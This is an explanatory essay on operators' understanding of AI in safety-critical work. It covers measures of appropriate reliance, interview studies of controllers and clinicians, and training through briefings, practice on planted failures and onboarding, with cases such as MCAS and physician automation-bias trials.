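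People's ratings of their own situation awareness have a similar weakness, in that they correspond poorly to measured awareness. According to Moens and colleagues, the ratings seem to reflect confidence and workload instead, and people who have just succeeded at a task may rate their awareness highly even if it was poor. Yet researchers have relied heavily on such measures. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) found only 13 suitable empirical studies published between 2011 and April 2023, and the most common measures were subjective ones such as perceptions, trust and attitudes.

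Operators' satisfaction with explanations is still worth measuring for other purposes. Operators may ignore an explanation that irritates them, even if it is accurate, and designers can learn from low ratings that something is unclear. High ratings are much harder to interpret, because we would expect them both from operators who understand the system and from operators who wrongly think they do.

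### Two rates of acceptance

Observed reliance is a record of what operators do when the system gives them advice. Reliance is appropriate when operators accept the system's correct recommendations and reject its wrong ones. A single acceptance rate mixes the two cases, so measuring appropriate reliance requires two rates. These are the share of correct recommendations that operators accept, which should be high, and the share of wrong recommendations that they accept, which measures over-reliance and should be low.

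Suppose an operator deals with 100 recommendations from a system before a training course and another 100 after it, and 90 of each 100 are right. The figures are invented, and the last row assumes that accepting a wrong recommendation is ten times as bad as rejecting a right one.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, out of 90 | 85 (94%) | 81 (90%) |
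| Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 10 | 8 (80%) | 3 (30%) |
| Total errors | 5 + 8 = 13 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| Cost | 5 × 1 + 8 × 10 = 85 | 9 × 1 + 3 × 10 = 39 |

The course hardly changed the operator's total number of errors, but it more than halved the harm from them. She now makes fewer of the serious errors, which are accepting wrong recommendations, and a few more of the less serious ones, which are rejecting right recommendations. If she had rejected nine more recommendations at random, she would have accepted about 77 right ones and 7 wrong ones. Five of the nine she did reject were wrong, so she had learned something about which to reject and had not just become warier of them all.

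Whether the change is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does in the operator's work. When an alert tells a pilot to climb to avoid another aircraft, following it usually does little harm even if it is wrong, but ignoring it can be deadly if it is right. If rejecting a right recommendation were ten times as harmful as accepting a wrong one, the same course would have raised the total harm from 58 to 93. With these figures, the training reduces total harm as long as accepting a wrong recommendation is more than 0.8 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. Reporting both error rates lets a hospital or an airline weight them by the harm each error does in its own work.

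The second rate is usually harder to measure. In the example it rests on only ten cases, so five fewer mistakes is weak evidence about one person. A system that gets one recommendation in a thousand wrong would have to make about 10,000 to produce ten errors. Testers can add errors in a simulation, but operators may notice that the system is failing unusually often and become more suspicious than they would be at work.

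Reliance is also only indirect evidence of understanding. A doctor who makes her own diagnosis first, and accepts the program's advice whenever it agrees with her, may usually accept correct advice and reject wrong advice without knowing anything about the program. Another doctor may know its weaknesses well but accept a wrong recommendation because she has no time to check it. Testers can better distinguish these cases if they record the operator's own answer before she sees the advice, and then ask whether she expects the system to be right.

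### Testing the people who approve a system

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing the understanding of the managers and officials who decide whether to deploy a highly capable AI system, rather than that of the operators who will use it. Such decisions often rely on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a particular use. A good safety case used to be reasonable evidence that its writers understood the system, but Barrett and colleagues argue that it no longer is when people work in haste and AI can generate documents that look coherent.

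One proposal is that the decision-maker should prepare a statement claiming that she understands enough to make the decision, and support it by demonstrating five abilities. She should be able to reason from the evidence to the main claims, explain the argument in her own words, predict how it would change if the circumstances did, challenge it by finding plausible objections, and say how it would need revising. The suggested tests include defending the safety case without help from AI and responding to automated output that is plausible but logically flawed. These tests require much more than a signature or a feeling of confidence, and would make the illusion of explanatory depth harder to sustain.

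The decision-maker also lists what she does not understand and states whether the decision depends on it. She may rely on someone else's understanding, but she must justify doing so. Barrett and colleagues tried the method in a 12-week role-play about a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. Preparing the statements made team members admit gaps in their understanding of a case they had worked on. Barrett and colleagues devised tests for all five abilities, but nobody has taken them yet, so it is unknown whether people who pass would make better decisions.

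An operator with seconds to act cannot prepare a statement of this kind, but an instructor could use similar tests beforehand. The list of gaps may be the most useful part to adopt. If a doctor cannot say how a sepsis program weighs a blood test, that gap matters only if knowing the answer would change how she responds to an alert.

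## What operators ask to know, and whether they need to know how the system works inside

Researchers in several fields have asked operators what they need to know about AI systems. These studies often involved small groups, and some were about systems that the operators had to imagine. The answers show what information operators want and when they think they would have time for it. They don't establish whether the information would improve operators' work, since people can want information that doesn't help them and overlook information that would.

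### Air traffic controllers

Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025), in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, interviewed eight licensed air traffic controllers from four countries for two to three and a half hours each. They asked each controller to imagine managing a busy sector when an AI system detects a conflict (two aircraft on course to pass too close to each other). The system advises turning one aircraft and changing the other's altitude. They then went through 11 goals a controller might have in this situation, such as making sure the advice is safe or settling a disagreement with it, and asked whether the controller would need an explanation for each.

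All eight controllers needed explanations to write a report afterwards, and seven needed them to justify a decision to a supervisor. Six needed them to learn from the system, or to find out why it had treated two similar conflicts differently, although two controllers said that this mattered more after live work. Only half needed explanations when they disagreed with the advice, and seven did not need them when they agreed with it.

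The controllers also ranked safety as the most important goal and the goals involving reports and supervisors as the least important, though with only eight people the differences could be due to chance. A designer who went only by the number of requests would build a tool for paperwork instead. Some of the demand for such a tool had little to do with understanding the system, since two controllers liked the idea that AI could write a report "in a way that protects me".

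Controllers save time by skipping the explanation when they agree with the advice, but their agreement is only weak evidence that the advice is right. If a controller and the system have both overlooked a third aircraft, a list of the aircraft the system considered might reveal the omission, but a controller who agrees with the advice has no reason to open it. Five of the eight controllers also thought explanations unnecessary when they doubted the system as a whole, and one said that distrust would make people sceptical of any explanation it gave.

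For live work, the controllers suggested brief information on demand, such as a "Why?" button that highlights the relevant traffic on the radar screen. For later analysis, they wanted more detail, with a radar playback of the traffic at the time.

In *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work*, Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues (2023) reviewed 48 articles from 1980 to 2022 as groundwork for AI systems that would work alongside pilots and controllers. They also advised giving explanations at quiet times, when there are no conflicts to resolve. They found that developers need information about a model's internal operations, while end users mainly need to know about its results and behaviour. Expert users such as controllers and doctors want these explained in the terms of their profession rather than those of the technology. The review predates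 today's AI assistants and draws on many fields, so it is better evidence of a general pattern than of what controllers specifically want.

Controllers can only ask about AI if they know it is there. For a doctoral thesis in law at the University of Cape Town, *The impact of air traffic management automation on the human performance*, Hendrikse (2025) surveyed controllers and found that none could say how air traffic management currently uses AI. Hendrikse, who used to work in air traffic services in Johannesburg, went further in an August 2026 article on allAfrica, writing that no participant knew how AI was already used in their own operations. The research was South African, but respondents also came from the United States, Canada, Europe, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the United Arab Emirates. The survey was qualitative, so it cannot show how common this lack of knowledge is among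 controllers generally.

A controller who doesn't know how her industry uses AI has a gap in her AI literacy, but if she doesn't know that a tool on her own screen uses it, she lacks general understanding of that tool. She may mistake a prediction learned from past flights for a calculation from known rules, and she has no reason to ask what data the developers used. Most of the surveyed controllers said they did not trust AI, but that distrust is of little use as a safeguard if they can't tell which tools use it.

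### Clinicians

*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), a study of complex clinical decisions, suggests that doctors and nurses want different information at different points in their reasoning. The study combined observation of care teams with sessions in which clinicians thought aloud while using AI interfaces. Some clinicians resisted bringing AI into their decisions at all. Many others found it useful, and used its information to interpret measurements, judge the patient's overall state, or form and evaluate a treatment plan. They had detailed and differing opinions about which kinds of information would help. For example, a doctor might look again at a blood test because of a risk score, but the score would not help her choose between two drugs.

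Clinicians also have to explain decisions to patients. *Developer Insights into Designing AI-Based Computer Perception Tools* (2025) reports the views of developers whose software draws inferences from observations of patients. Many thought clinicians needed to understand an output well enough to evaluate it and explain its logic to the patient. They favoured quick summaries for fast-paced settings and more detail for complex cases. Clinicians themselves might have answered differently, but the developers' views fit the finding of Theis and colleagues that medical professionals want to know what a result means for different groups of patients and whether other experts would consider it valid.

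### Vehicles, power grids and railways

Theis and colleagues also describe research on what different people on and around autonomous vessels needed to know. Developers, engineers and expert users wanted information about the models and their training data. Operators, crew and safety attendants wanted to know the vessel's current state and intention, where its control ended and theirs began, and when to intervene. Passengers wanted confirmation that the vessel could detect other objects and avoid hitting them.

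The driver of a partly automated car probably needs much the same information as a ship's crew, because she too must know whether the car is steering, what it is about to do and when to take over. If the car can drive itself completely on some roads, her needs there are closer to a passenger's. But this is an inference from ships, and unlike crews, most drivers have had no formal training on their particular car and may have only a second or two to respond.

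The evidence on power grids and railways comes more from companies than from their control-room staff. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, draws on a workshop with two power-grid operators, the German and Swiss railways, and Portugal's air traffic service. It describes how grid engineers work out remedies for an overloaded line by hand and test them in a simulation. To judge an AI system's recommendation, an engineer would need the current state of the grid, forecasts of supply and demand, and a list of the remedies available at that moment. Some equipment has to cool down before anyone can switch it again, so a sensible recommendation may be impossible to carry out.

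Railway dispatchers need to know how a proposed change would affect trains outside their own area, because holding one train to let another pass can cause delays that spread through the network for hours. They may also have information that the system lacks, such as a local event that will crowd a platform. To use it well, they need to know what the system leaves out.

### How pace and authority change the need

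In most of these fields, operators want to know what the system is doing or proposing, what it took into account, what its limits are and when they should step in. They want its reasons explained in terms of the aircraft, patients or trains they work with. The fields differ more in when operators can use this information and how much they need, which depends on how fast events move and who has authority to decide.

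Mussi and colleagues describe a measure for power grids called the last time to decide, which is the deadline for an action to take effect minus the time the action needs. Suppose an overloaded line will disconnect automatically at 14:20 and a remedy takes 12 minutes to work. The engineer must decide by 14:08. If the recommendation arrives at 13:50, she can read an explanation and run her own simulation. If it arrives at 14:07, she needs the proposed action, its likely effect and perhaps one reason to doubt it. The same engineer may face both situations in one shift, so a designer learns little from labelling a whole profession "time-critical". Air traffic supervisors similarly replan some sectors an hour or two ahead and others within minutes.

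The purpose of an explanation depends partly on who has authority over the decision. Mussi and colleagues describe two arrangements that railways are exploring. In one, an AI system reschedules trains and carries out its decisions, while a supervisor reviews its performance and adjusts settings such as the delay that triggers a change. She needs to know how well the system has performed over many decisions and what a new setting would do. In the other, a dispatcher and an AI assistant work out each change together, so the dispatcher needs to compare the alternatives for that change. A person who must answer for a decision also needs reasons she can give to somebody else. That explains why controllers wanted explanations for supervisors and reports even though they considered these the least important part of their work.

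### Is it enough to know when a system fails?

Few of the requests from operators concern a model's internal calculations. One could conclude that training and displays should tell operators when a system fails and leave out how it works. The argument for this has four premises:

1. An operator needs to know something about a system only if it could change what she does.
2. What she can do with an output is accept it, reject it, check it or take over.
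3. The right choice depends on how likely the output is to be wrong in this case, and on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.
4. She can learn when the system is likely to be wrong from test results and experience, without knowing how it works.

If all four are true, an operator needs to know when the system fails but not how it works.

People use many devices safely without knowing how they work inside. Most drivers know that brakes are less effective on ice, but couldn't describe how an anti-lock system works. Doctors have used inhaled anaesthetics since the 1840s, although scientists still do not fully understand how these drugs cause unconsciousness. Anaesthetists can use them safely because they know the doses, the side effects and which patients are at risk. Training time is also limited, so an hour on how a neural network adjusts its weights leaves operators less time to study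 examples of its failures. They won't reason about weights anyway when they have only a minute to act.

Interviews with professionals only partly support this argument. For *Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 people who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems, many of them for military or intelligence work. Only about half always wanted explanations or thought they needed better ones, and one could not recall ever needing to understand an algorithm in detail. But 11 of the 18 said that they or others sometimes had to look into the technical details. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that people need to know how a system fails and misleads as much as they need to know how it works. Only four interviewees described themselves as end users, and that was not their main role at the time, so the findings apply more to people who build, buy and evaluate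 systems than to operators.

The second premise doesn't cover operators who have to justify their decisions. A doctor who accepts a system's correct recommendation may still owe her patient a reason for it, and the system's error rate is a weak reason. Some operators therefore need explanations of particular outputs, but it doesn't follow that they need to know how the system works inside, because the patient is unlikely to want that explained.

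The more serious objection is to the fourth premise. A record of past failures covers only situations that have already occurred, and an operator needs help most when something new happens. To apply the record to a new case, she has to decide which earlier cases it resembles, which requires some idea of what caused the failures. A record of earlier spells of interference misled the officers of the Royal Majesty. An officer who knew that the two positions compared by the alarm could come from the same data would have realised that its silence was no evidence that the positions were correct, even if he had never seen it fail in this way. Theis and colleagues likewise report that causal information helps people make decisions in unfamiliar situations.

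A defender of the argument can reply that the autopilot and the alarm followed written rules, so there was a simple fact to learn. A machine-learned model may contain no such fact. An operator could know that a program passes an image through many layers of weighted sums and still not know which scans it will get wrong. Methods meant to show which inputs mattered are not always reliable. Theis and colleagues cite research in which some of them did not accurately represent how a model got from input to output. An operator who believed an inaccurate account might become more confident without being better informed. Even a true account may do harm, since Theis and colleagues also cite evidence that causal information can make people less accurate when they already have experience of the subject.

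This reply is convincing about the inside of the model, but many causes of a system's errors lie outside it. Developers can usually say what data they trained the model on, which inputs it receives, what happens when one is missing, and whether two apparently independent readings share a source. These are causal facts, and an operator can use them in situations that nobody has tested. A doctor who knows that a sepsis program learned only from adults' records has a reason to distrust it on a children's ward before it makes a mistake there. The professionals whom Hoffman and colleagues interviewed asked for this kind of knowledge more often than they asked about the model's inner workings. Most wanted to know about the data, or to see how the output changed in further examples. Several preferred to "poke around", changing an input to see what happened.

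Hoffman and colleagues also give the example of machine translation, which has tended to go wrong on idioms and colloquial phrases. A user who knows this can be suspicious of an idiom she has never seen the system translate, even if she knows nothing about the network. She has learned more than a list of past mistakes, because she knows what kind of phrase causes them. The argument that operators need only know when a system fails is therefore close to right if it means they need a rule with some causal basis, but wrong if it means a record of errors and an overall error rate are enough.

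A doctor who understands the causes outside the model knows to be careful on the children's ward, but not whether a particular alert is wrong, and her knowledge may be out of date after an update. She may also need to consult someone who knows more. Hoffman and colleagues found that people often wanted access to a trusted engineer or an experienced user, and that they sometimes learned more by sitting beside a developer than from any prepared explanation. An operator can't do that during an emergency, but her instructor can do it beforehand.

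### What people request and what improves their work

Most of this evidence concerns what people say they want, and research on explanations in medicine often relies only on what participants report. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists studies that judged a system's usefulness by asking participants whether they found it useful, or which explanation had helped them most. It also lists studies that examined decisions, for example by measuring whether therapists' assessments agreed more closely when they had the system's help. Closer agreement doesn't necessarily mean better assessments, since the therapists could all be following the same wrong advice.

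In *Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026), 14 health professionals in Bangladesh compared types of explanation for an AI assessment of risk in pregnancy. Each considered three cases, and they chose a hybrid explanation in 30 of the 42 responses. All of them had less than five years of clinical experience, so more senior doctors might choose differently. The result can help a designer decide which version to try first, but it does not show that the hybrid version helped anyone spot a wrong assessment.

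Fennedy and colleagues cite two studies, from 2022 and 2023, in which controllers preferred a version with no explanation. They also describe MAHALO, a European project that varied how closely the system's advice matched controllers' own way of solving conflicts and how much the display revealed about the system's reasoning. The project measured acceptance, agreement, workload and the controllers' opinions. How closely the advice matched affected the results, but how much the display revealed had no such overall effect. These were older prototypes, and none of those measures shows directly whether controllers could tell good advice from bad. A display that left average acceptance unchanged could still have led controllers to accept more good advice and less bad advice.

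Explanations do sometimes improve performance. Hoffman and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which explanations helped people with a simple judgement task, although the benefit may not carry over to a control room. Operators' requests can mislead designers, because operators may ask for causal detail that makes the more experienced among them less accurate, and may not ask for a warning about a weakness they have never encountered. The controllers in Hendrikse's survey, for example, could not have asked about the limits of AI tools they didn't know they were using.

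Interviews remain the best way to learn which words operators understand, when they could look at a screen and what they would ignore. To find out what information helps, researchers have to give it to some operators and not others, then count the right and wrong recommendations each group accepts. Such a trial should include explanations operators say they can do without. Seven of the eight controllers wanted no explanation of advice they agreed with. Researchers could show that explanation to half of a larger group in a simulator, using scenarios where the obvious solution is wrong, and measure how often controllers caught a mistake they shared with the system and how many seconds the explanation added.

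## What training before use provides

Operators often have no time to read an explanation while they work, but they may be able to work one out from what they learned beforehand. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls this "latent explainability" in its guidance on machine learning (second issue, March 2024). Users learn in training how a system works. During operation, they combine this knowledge with what they can see and "compute their own explanation" of what the system has done.

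Suppose an AI assistant advises a pilot with a sick passenger to fly past the nearest airport and land at the next one, and displays only that recommendation. The pilot learned in training that the assistant compares runway length, weather and fuel but has no information about hospitals. She knows that the nearest runway is short and wet, so she can infer why the assistant passed it over. She also knows that she must find out for herself which airport is closer to a hospital.

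An explanation that an operator works out for herself may be wrong. For example, the assistant might have rejected the nearest airport because its database wrongly lists the runway as closed. The officers of the Royal Majesty also reasoned from what they knew of their equipment, and were wrong. Latent explainability can help only operators whose general understanding is accurate, and EASA offers it as a design consideration, not an experimental finding.

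In its guidance, EASA also asks for training in what to do when a system reports that conditions are outside those it was designed for, or that confidence in an output is low. Without this training, a pilot who first sees such a warning in flight has to improvise a response. EASA adds that users could learn how their airline has customised the system before using it. Otherwise, a pilot who changes employers may expect recommendations that the new airline's settings rule out.

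The guidance was written in anticipation of later rules and does not itself create a legal duty to train. EASA (2026) has since invited comments on a proposed third issue of the guidance, which also covers operations where the human user is remote or absent. In a paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA lists training, alerting, override and recovery among the elements of a workable human role.

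### Briefing operators on purpose and limits

The quickest way to build general understanding is to tell operators what a system is for and where it fails. To learn what such a briefing should contain, Cai and colleagues interviewed 21 pathologists for *"Hello AI"* (2019) before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for individual predictions, the pathologists wanted to know the program's strengths and weaknesses, the medical standards it reflected, and what its developers had optimised it to do. They compared this with what they know about colleagues they ask for second opinions, such as whether a colleague tends to grade tumours severely.

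How a doctor should interpret a program's output depends on what the program was optimised for. For example, if 50 of 1,000 tissue samples contain cancer, developers who want to miss as few cancers as possible might produce a program that flags 48 of the 50, along with 95 of the 950 healthy samples. Only about a third of its flags (48 of 143) are then correct, while 2 of the 857 unflagged samples contain cancer. A pathologist who knows this will treat a flag as a reason to look closely and the absence of one as fairly strong reassurance. If she assumes that the developers tried to avoid false alarms, she will trust the flags too much and the absence of a flag too little.

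Cai and colleagues recorded only requests. Beggiato and Krems (2013) came closer to testing the effect of a briefing. They ran a simulator study of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. They divided 51 drivers into three groups and gave one group a correct description of the system, another an incomplete description and the third an incorrect description. All the drivers then used the same system on several drives over a few weeks.

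Drivers given the correct description trusted and accepted the system more over time, while those whose description left out possible problems trusted it less and less. Problems reduced trust little when drivers had known about them in advance. With experience, the groups' mental models also became more alike and closer to the correct description, which suggests that practice can make up for a poor briefing. But drivers can correct their mental models only for situations they encounter, and a simulator lets them encounter dangerous ones safely.

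A briefing also affects how well people feel they understand a system. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier work with a simulated diagnosis system. Explaining single decisions made users more satisfied at the time, while explaining how the whole system worked affected their final judgements of how well they understood it. Neither result shows that users could predict the system's behaviour any better.

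### The function missing from the Boeing 737 MAX manual

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. Another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed on 10 March 2019 and killed 157. In both aircraft, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down. Engineers had written the rules for MCAS, which was not AI, and pilots could have learned from one sentence that it existed and what set it off.

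Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual and training with the agreement of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The company assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction as a runaway stabiliser, in which the movable surface on the tail that trims the aircraft moves when it should not. Pilots already had a procedure for this, which included switching off the electric motor that drives the stabiliser. On this reasoning, pilots did not need to know the cause to recognise the symptom and respond.

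The day before the crash, another crew had the same fault on the same Lion Air aircraft. They switched off the stabiliser motor and landed safely, with help from a third pilot in the cockpit. The next day's crew repeatedly trimmed the nose back up but did not complete the procedure. MCAS stopped when the pilots used their trim switches but later restarted, so the fault did not look like a continuous stabiliser runaway. The same faulty sensor also set off other warnings. Indonesia's accident investigators concluded that the lack of guidance on MCAS had made it harder for crews to respond properly.

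A pilot who knew about MCAS could have connected the sensor's reading with the repeated nose-down movements and expected another one. Without that knowledge, the crew had no basis for an explanation. But the knowledge alone might not have saved them. Boeing had told airlines about the function by the time of the Ethiopian accident. The Ethiopian crew switched off the motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual trim wheel far enough. After they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again. When the FAA allowed the aircraft to return to service in November 2020, it required simulator training as well as software changes. Reading about MCAS could give pilots an explanation, but they also needed practice using it during several simultaneous alarms, and an aircraft they could still control.

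### Practice on chosen failures

Operators learn what a failure looks like through practice. Mueller and colleagues recommend letting users experience a system's successes and failures, especially at its boundary conditions, the limits beyond which it stops working well. They warn that randomly chosen examples may not help. If a sepsis program is right 95% of the time, a random set of 20 cases will contain about one error, which is too few to show a pattern.

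An instructor can instead use matched pairs from either side of the error boundary, like the two patients who differ only in whether they have just had surgery. The trainee predicts what the program will do with each, sees its output, and says why she thinks the outputs were right or wrong before the instructor tells her the cause. Because only one fact differs, the pair resembles a small experiment. Explaining the outputs also helps her learn. The instructor then gives her new pairs to see whether she has learned a rule or only remembers the examples.

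Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, ran a similar study with a video game. Participants commanded two groups of soldiers defending a base, and could hand one group over to an AI agent. The researchers had built the agent to fail in about a third of the rounds, under conditions such as an enemy in the bottom-left quarter of the map and an odd number of soldiers. The agent's soldiers then walked towards the enemy without attacking. Participants therefore did better if they learned when to use the agent.

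In a study by Druce and colleagues, an experimenter guided each participant through an interface that replayed earlier games and showed what had driven the AI agent's actions. Several times, participants read explanations aloud and said what they thought the explanations meant. They then explored the interface freely. Afterwards they had better mental models of the agent and scored higher when playing with it. The study found no evidence of significant improvement without the explanations. With them, participants became better at choosing when to use the agent, and many also moved their own soldiers to draw enemies away from the quarter of the map where the agent failed.

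The planted failures followed rules that a person could state in a sentence, so the experiment shows that people can learn such rules and act on them. The failures of a real system may not follow such simple rules. An earlier version of the experiment, with a more complicated game, had little success. Druce and colleagues concluded that the hour or so available was too short to teach people with no background in AI how the agent in that game behaved.

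### Teaching regions where the system errs

The shape of an error boundary affects how hard it is to learn. Bansal and colleagues studied this in *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), using an artificial task in which people judged objects with the help of an AI system. They could accept the system's recommendation or do the work themselves, and a wrong decision cost them much more than a right one earned. They learned when the system was wrong from feedback. The researchers controlled the system's errors, so they could change the boundary while keeping everything else the same.

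Bansal and colleagues varied how many conditions it took to describe the boundary of the system's errors. A system that fails on all small objects has a simpler boundary than one that fails on small red squares and large blue circles. They also varied how consistently the system failed within the boundary, such as whether it got every small object wrong or only some. People worked better with the system when the boundary was simple and the errors were consistent. Tasks with more features were harder because there were more possible rules to consider.

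A hospital choosing between two programs might therefore do better with the slightly less accurate one if its staff can learn when it fails. Druce and colleagues suggest the same about simpler and more consistent agents. But if the staff have no better way to decide those cases themselves, knowing that the program is weak there helps them little, and the more accurate program is probably the better choice.

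Developers of a real system must find the boundary before anyone can teach it. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) describes a partly automatic way to find it for use in onboarding, which means introducing people to a system before they work with it. The method starts with a set of cases for which the right answers, the system's outputs and people's tendency to rely on it are known or estimated. An algorithm represents each case as a point, with similar cases close together, and looks for regions where people rely on the system too much or too little. Training can then skip weaknesses that people already allow for and focus on cases where they would otherwise misjudge whether to rely on the system.

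A language model then describes each region in words. The procedure checks the description against cases inside and outside the region, and has the model revise any description that fits the wrong ones. For a program that detects traffic lights in pictures, a description might be "motorway scenes at night". In the onboarding session, a person works through examples from the region, receives feedback, and is then told the rule for when to rely on the program.

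Mozannar and colleagues tested the method with people detecting traffic lights in degraded images, and onboarding raised their accuracy by about 5%. It had no clear benefit when people answered questions with help from a language model, possibly because the model's written answers already gave them some idea of when to trust it. Telling people during the task whether to rely on the AI, without onboarding them first, did not help either. People have to judge this advice too, and without training they have little basis for doing so.

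The experiment gave ordinary participants short tasks in 2023, so it does not show that onboarding would help radiologists or pilots. The method also needs cases with known answers from the place where the system will operate. If those cases include no images from a hospital's older scanner, developers cannot use the method to find the errors that scanner causes.

### Physicians who had taken a course in AI

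Since 2025, trials with doctors have used more general training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what large language models (systems that generate text, such as ChatGPT) can do, how to write requests to them, and how to evaluate their output critically. Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice too readily, leads to over-reliance.

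The study ran from June to August 2025. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive unaltered recommendations and the other half to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Assessors scored the diagnoses, the supporting arguments and the proposed next steps without knowing which group each physician was in.

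Physicians with flawed advice scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those with unaltered advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians with flawed advice also made the correct diagnosis their first choice in fewer cases, 76.1% against 90.5%. If these averages cover all six cases and the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those three was about twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the flawed-advice average includes physicians who may never have seen the errors.

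The trial shows that 20 hours of instruction did not make these physicians immune to bad advice. It can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or more. The course mainly taught AI literacy. Even perfect knowledge of where ChatGPT usually fails would have helped little, because the researchers had chosen where to put the errors. Physicians could catch these errors only by checking the recommendations against the patient's details and their own medical knowledge, so the trial tested the habit of checking more than general understanding of the system.

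Training can also leave people relying on a system too little. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports an earlier trial, also in Pakistan, in which 58 trained physicians completed the study. Those with access to a language model scored 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. But the model working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who could use it. They must have failed to ask for some of its good advice, rejected it, or used it badly. A course that only warned them about errors might have widened that gap. The researchers concluded that physicians need education in AI, but the trial measured only the benefit of access to the model, because both groups had been trained.

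A third trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested an addition to training. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians judged six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a coloured rating of how accurate each recommendation was likely to be, based on three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians who saw only the recommendations, though the confidence interval (1.4 to 13.9) means the benefit could be small. Trained physicians can evidently still benefit from being told which cases to check. To measure the effect of the training itself, researchers would have to train a random half of the physicians and test all of them with the same mixture of correct and wrong advice.

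Some educators have begun to combine instruction with practice. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which second-year medical students attended a lecture on the abilities and limits of AI and then used a chatbot in a purpose-built application. After hearing that chatbots make confident mistakes, students can find out whether they notice one.

### False impressions that persist

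People come to training with expectations about how the system will behave. The players in the study by Druce and colleagues had typically spent 50 to 100 hours on the game, and expected the agent to behave like the computer opponents that commercial developers supply. After seeing a few failures, some called the agent "terrible" and were reluctant to use it, although it performed well in most rounds. Others attributed human motives to it, and one thought it was "scared of the big enemies". Players also came up with elaborate tactical explanations for simple behaviour, such as attacking whatever was nearest.

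Some participants understood a correct explanation and still rejected it. They couldn't think why anyone would fail in that way, and a person wouldn't have. An instructor who explains the facts once may therefore change trainees' beliefs very little. Druce and colleagues had most success with sharply contrasting examples of good and bad behaviour, explained consistently and in the terms of the game. The contrasts probably helped because they showed results that the old belief could not explain. For example, an agent that was afraid of large enemies would not readily attack one when the number of soldiers was even.

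Successful demonstrations can also mislead. Druce and colleagues trained another agent to play an older game, in which it appeared to dodge enemies and seek out unvisited parts of the board. When they removed the enemies, or marked parts of the board as already visited, its score collapsed. The agent had learned what to do in particular situations but had no general rule for avoiding enemies. A person who had watched only its successful games could reasonably have concluded that it had one. Before instructors teach operators why a system acts as it does, developers need to test that explanation by changing the conditions.

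A run of correct outputs may have a similar effect on professionals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

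Experience in radiology gave some protection, but even the best group was wrong on more than half of the mammograms with bad suggestions. The experiment had no group that saw errors from the start, so it does not show how much the ten correct suggestions contributed to these mistakes. It still gives instructors a reason not to open a course with a flawless demonstration. Opening with a string of failures could lead trainees to give up on the system, like the players who gave up on the agent. Trainees need to see both successes and failures early on, and to learn how often each occurs in ordinary work.

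### Fading knowledge and rare failures

Knowledge that operators don't use tends to fade, as Bainbridge argued about the skills of people who monitor automatic plants. Beggiato and Krems found that drivers who had read about a limitation of the cruise control in a briefing but never encountered it tended to lose it from their mental models within the weeks of the study. A briefing matters most for such limitations, because operators cannot learn about them from experience.

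Suppose a program makes a certain dangerous error once in 2,000 recommendations, and a doctor handles 40 a week. On average she will see the error about once a year. Between errors she sees nearly 2,000 recommendations without it, and each gives her a little more reason to stop looking for it. A refresher course that repeats the whole syllabus mostly covers things her work already teaches her. It would be better for her to rehearse the errors she hasn't seen since the last course, and to rehearse the dangerous ones more often.

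Planted errors in a simulator may also make a doctor so suspicious of the AI that she rejects good advice on the ward. To counter this, instructors can tell her how often errors really occur and end the training with a long series of ordinary cases in which a failure may or may not appear. The series also tests whether she still checks the AI's advice after an hour without a failure, which a concentrated lesson on failures cannot do.

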